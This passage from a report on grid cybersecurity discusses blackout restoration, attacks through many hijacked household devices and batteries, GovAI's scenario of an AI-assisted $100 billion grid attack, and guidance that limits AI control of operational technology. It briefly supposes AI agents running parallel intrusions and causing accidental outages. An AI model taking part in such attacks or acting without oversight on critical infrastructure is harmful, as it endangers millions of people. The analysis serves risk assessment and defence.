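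Grid operators depend less on public mobile networks than those networks depend on the grid. Many have their own fibre along the power lines, and protective relays work without any connection. The Polish wind and solar farms that lost remote contact in December 2025 kept generating. But mobile networks often carry data from smart meters, small substations and solar plants, and repair crews need to talk to the control room.

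Communications matter most during restoration. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that can start alone. They build small powered areas, called black-start islands, around these stations and then join them. According to Power Peak Digest, Spain had eight islands by 15:30, but some first attempts failed and some lines kept tripping. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. The expert panel's recommendations on restoration covered communication.

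An attacker who disrupted mobile service during a blackout could therefore prolong the blackout, which would drain more of the mobile sites' batteries. The evidence for such a combined attack consists only of argument. Models of the two networks together are hard to build, partly because data are hard to find, a problem that Jamieson et al. (2024) examine in a review of extreme-event simulation for Great Britain.

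### Many small devices at once

An attacker could bypass the control room and use customers' equipment. Air conditioners, car chargers and home batteries can increasingly be controlled over the internet, so an intruder might switch many of them on or off at once. The intruders in Anthropic's account claimed they could control customers' car chargers, which, if true, would be a small version of this.

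An attacker would have to switch about 430,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each within seconds to exceed the European reference loss. Together, those chargers would draw about 1% of consumption when continental Europe is using 300,000 megawatts. The attacker could switch off only chargers that are charging cars, and switch on only those with idle cars plugged in. Even then, the grid would not necessarily fail, because load shedding would still operate.

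Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor at Princeton University published the best-known simulations in 2018. In a model of Poland's grid at its summer peak, raising demand by 1% overloaded lines and started a cascade that cut off 86% of the load. An attacker would have needed to control about 210,000 air conditioners. In a small model of the western American grid, making all the generators disconnect required a sudden 30% increase in demand.

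Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick criticised this result a year later, using a model that represented protection equipment and automatic load shedding in much more detail. They simulated similar attacks on a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses. Some attacks split the grid or forced it to disconnect some customers, but its protections prevented a complete blackout. The share of load an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on how much spare capacity and protection the model includes, and the 1% figure, which comes from one model of Poland's grid in 2008, is weak evidence about grids in general.

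Both studies mainly covered overloaded lines and falling frequency, but the Iberian grid failed because of high voltage. An attacker who used compromised devices to raise voltage in a weak area might need to control less power, though this is an inference from one accident.

More recently, the security company Centrii calculated that compromising 5.4% of the grid batteries in Texas, around 1,500 units, could be enough to destabilise the state's grid and affect 30 million people, according to Batteries International. Centrii, which advises energy companies on this kind of risk, put the economic damage of a coordinated attack at $12 billion to $65 billion, and the cost of bringing the batteries up to a recognised security standard at $0.8 billion to $2.8 billion.

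The 5.4% figure looks low if lost power is the only danger. In a fleet of 15,000 megawatts, 5.4% is 810 megawatts, or a swing of 1,620 if every unit in that share went from full discharge to full charge. The Texas grid operator plans for the sudden loss of about 2,750 megawatts. Centrii's chief executive argues that an attack can cause a blackout without stopping generation, and the Iberian blackout gives some support to that view. An independent simulation using the grid's real protection settings would settle much of the disagreement.

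Sources disagree about whether small devices make grids safer or weaker. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (August 2026) warns that distributed equipment has greatly widened the area open to attack, and that AI models for grid control add further targets. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American applied-research laboratory, argues that spreading out generation and batteries can make blackouts harder to cause, because an attacker has to disrupt far more targets. That holds if the devices are controlled separately, but not if thousands of them obey one manufacturer's cloud service, because an attacker could then target that service alone.

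### A 100-billion-dollar attack

In July 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which analyses the most extreme grid scenario, an AI-assisted attack that causes $100 billion in damage. According to the analysis, this would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about $143 in damage per person per day.

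The scenario would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded grid cyberattack. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid left 225,000 customers without power for six hours, or 1.35 million customer-hours, compared with 16.8 billion person-hours in the scenario. Even the Iberian blackout, which affected some 55 million people for at most 16 hours, reached about 5% of the scenario's total.

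Van der Merwe considered two ways to cause a long blackout. An attacker could damage equipment that takes a long time to replace, or start a cascade of failures and then keep the grid from recovering. In this account, the main obstacle is organisation, because the attacker would need many different skills and would have to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither method depends on one difficult technical skill that an AI model might suddenly supply.

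The published summary gives no numerical probability. It argues that AI good enough to let less skilled attackers do this would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields. The leading states may already have the capacity, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation restrains them except during an active conflict. Former US officials make a similar point about retaliation in Axios' *The Big One* (2026), and also worry about outages that intruders cause by accident. Deterrence would not prevent mistakes by an intruder's AI agent.

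GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safety measures, and that attacks causing $10 billion are easier to carry out and may provide a better threshold. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that NotPetya, a 2017 worm (malware that spreads by itself), caused about $10 billion in damage, and that worst-case versions of such worms could plausibly have reached about $100 billion. For worms, GovAI sees a relatively narrow capability bottleneck, so a more capable AI model could change the risk more directly.

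The argument about coordination is persuasive for today's intrusions, which usually involve one organisation at a time. AI agents might weaken it, since an attacker could run many copies in parallel, as the group in Changsha already did against about fifty targets. But attacking a grid would also require the copies to act at the right moment on different equipment.

The assumptions behind earlier estimates of a huge blackout vary just as much. In 2015 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, described a hypothetical attack that would leave 93 million people in 15 American states without power, and gave it a benchmark return period of 1 in 200 (Fortune, 2015). Taken literally, that is a 0.5% chance each year, or about 5% over ten years. There is no record of comparable attacks to check this estimate against. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) compares the scenario with hurricanes and considers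 a cyberattack that blacks out tens of millions highly improbable. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, GovAI's John Halstead likewise says that past damage from cyberattacks is modest by the standards of catastrophes. Both judgements rest on past attacks by people, which cannot show how often much cheaper attacks would succeed.

### Guidance on how much a model may decide

Operators can reduce the harm from a misled model by limiting what it may do. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by those of the United States and Australia, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). The document places prediction models near the machinery and language models mostly in business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. It states that language models "almost certainly should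 not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false information.

Its other advice falls at several points along the path to harm.

The agencies recommend pushing data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access, to keep the system from becoming a route into that network. An attacker who took over a forecasting service could then read old measurements but would have no open connection to a breaker. The forecast could still be wrong, and someone would act on it.

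The agencies also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, and add that problems can escalate before operators notice. The Iberian blackout showed how little time there can be, so human approval is suitable for setting the next day's generation schedule but can't be the only defence against a fast cascade. For faster decisions, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds and other sensors to trigger human intervention, and falling back to ordinary automation or manual operation when the AI's output is poor.

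A fallback helps only if it does not rely on the same falsified meters. The agencies recommend training staff to check an AI system against other evidence, including voltage readings from another source and their own senses. Similarly, Xia found that the gate worked when it used meters outside the attacker's control.

The advice also deals with problems that appear only after years of use. Staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, as operators did to restore power in Ukraine in 2015. False alarms tire operators, so the agencies tell them to compare false positives with how often real events occur. Logs should record an AI system's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that investigators have the evidence to confirm manipulation.

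In the agencies' fictional example, a model reads data from an industrial generator and predicts failures 30 days ahead. If it is wrong, the company may replace a part too early. An attacker who manipulated the model could hide a developing fault or make the company waste money, but could not use it to switch off the generator, because the model only predicts failures.

Such limits reduce what companies can gain from AI. A systematic review discussed in CSIS's *AI for the Grid* found dozens of examples of AI improving on existing practice in energy systems, and companies that see those gains will want to give their models more freedom. The guidance is voluntary, and several companies that sell industrial security products contributed to it. Their involvement may explain some of the emphasis on monitoring, but the advice to keep manual operation and consider simpler technology first does little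 to increase their sales.

Some limits need the equipment makers' cooperation. The agencies report that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A utility may not know that a controller contains a model. The agencies advise buyers to ask for an inventory of a device's software, find out where the models run, and insist on being able to turn AI features off. Small utilities may have little power to demand this from a large supplier.

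### The EU AI Act

European law will make some of this advice mandatory. The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which includes public mobile networks, or in supplying electricity. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records, design for human oversight and, where relevant, protect the systems against poisoned data and inputs made to mislead them. Companies that use the systems will have to monitor them and assign competent people to oversee them. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027.

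Whether the Act's high-risk rules apply depends largely on what counts as a safety component. The Act's preamble describes a safety component as one that directly protects infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, and it excludes components used only for cybersecurity. On that reading, a learned detector of false grid measurements would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, although an attacker would have good reason to target it. A traffic-steering xApp whose failure slows people's data may also fall outside them.

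The Act's definition is wider in one respect, because it includes components whose failure endangers health, safety or property. A learned voltage controller that could damage equipment would fit this definition more easily than a wind-forecasting model, because reserves and human decisions come between a forecast error and any harm. Regulators and courts will have to settle the cases in between. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, so an operator could run an older model for years without meeting the new requirements.
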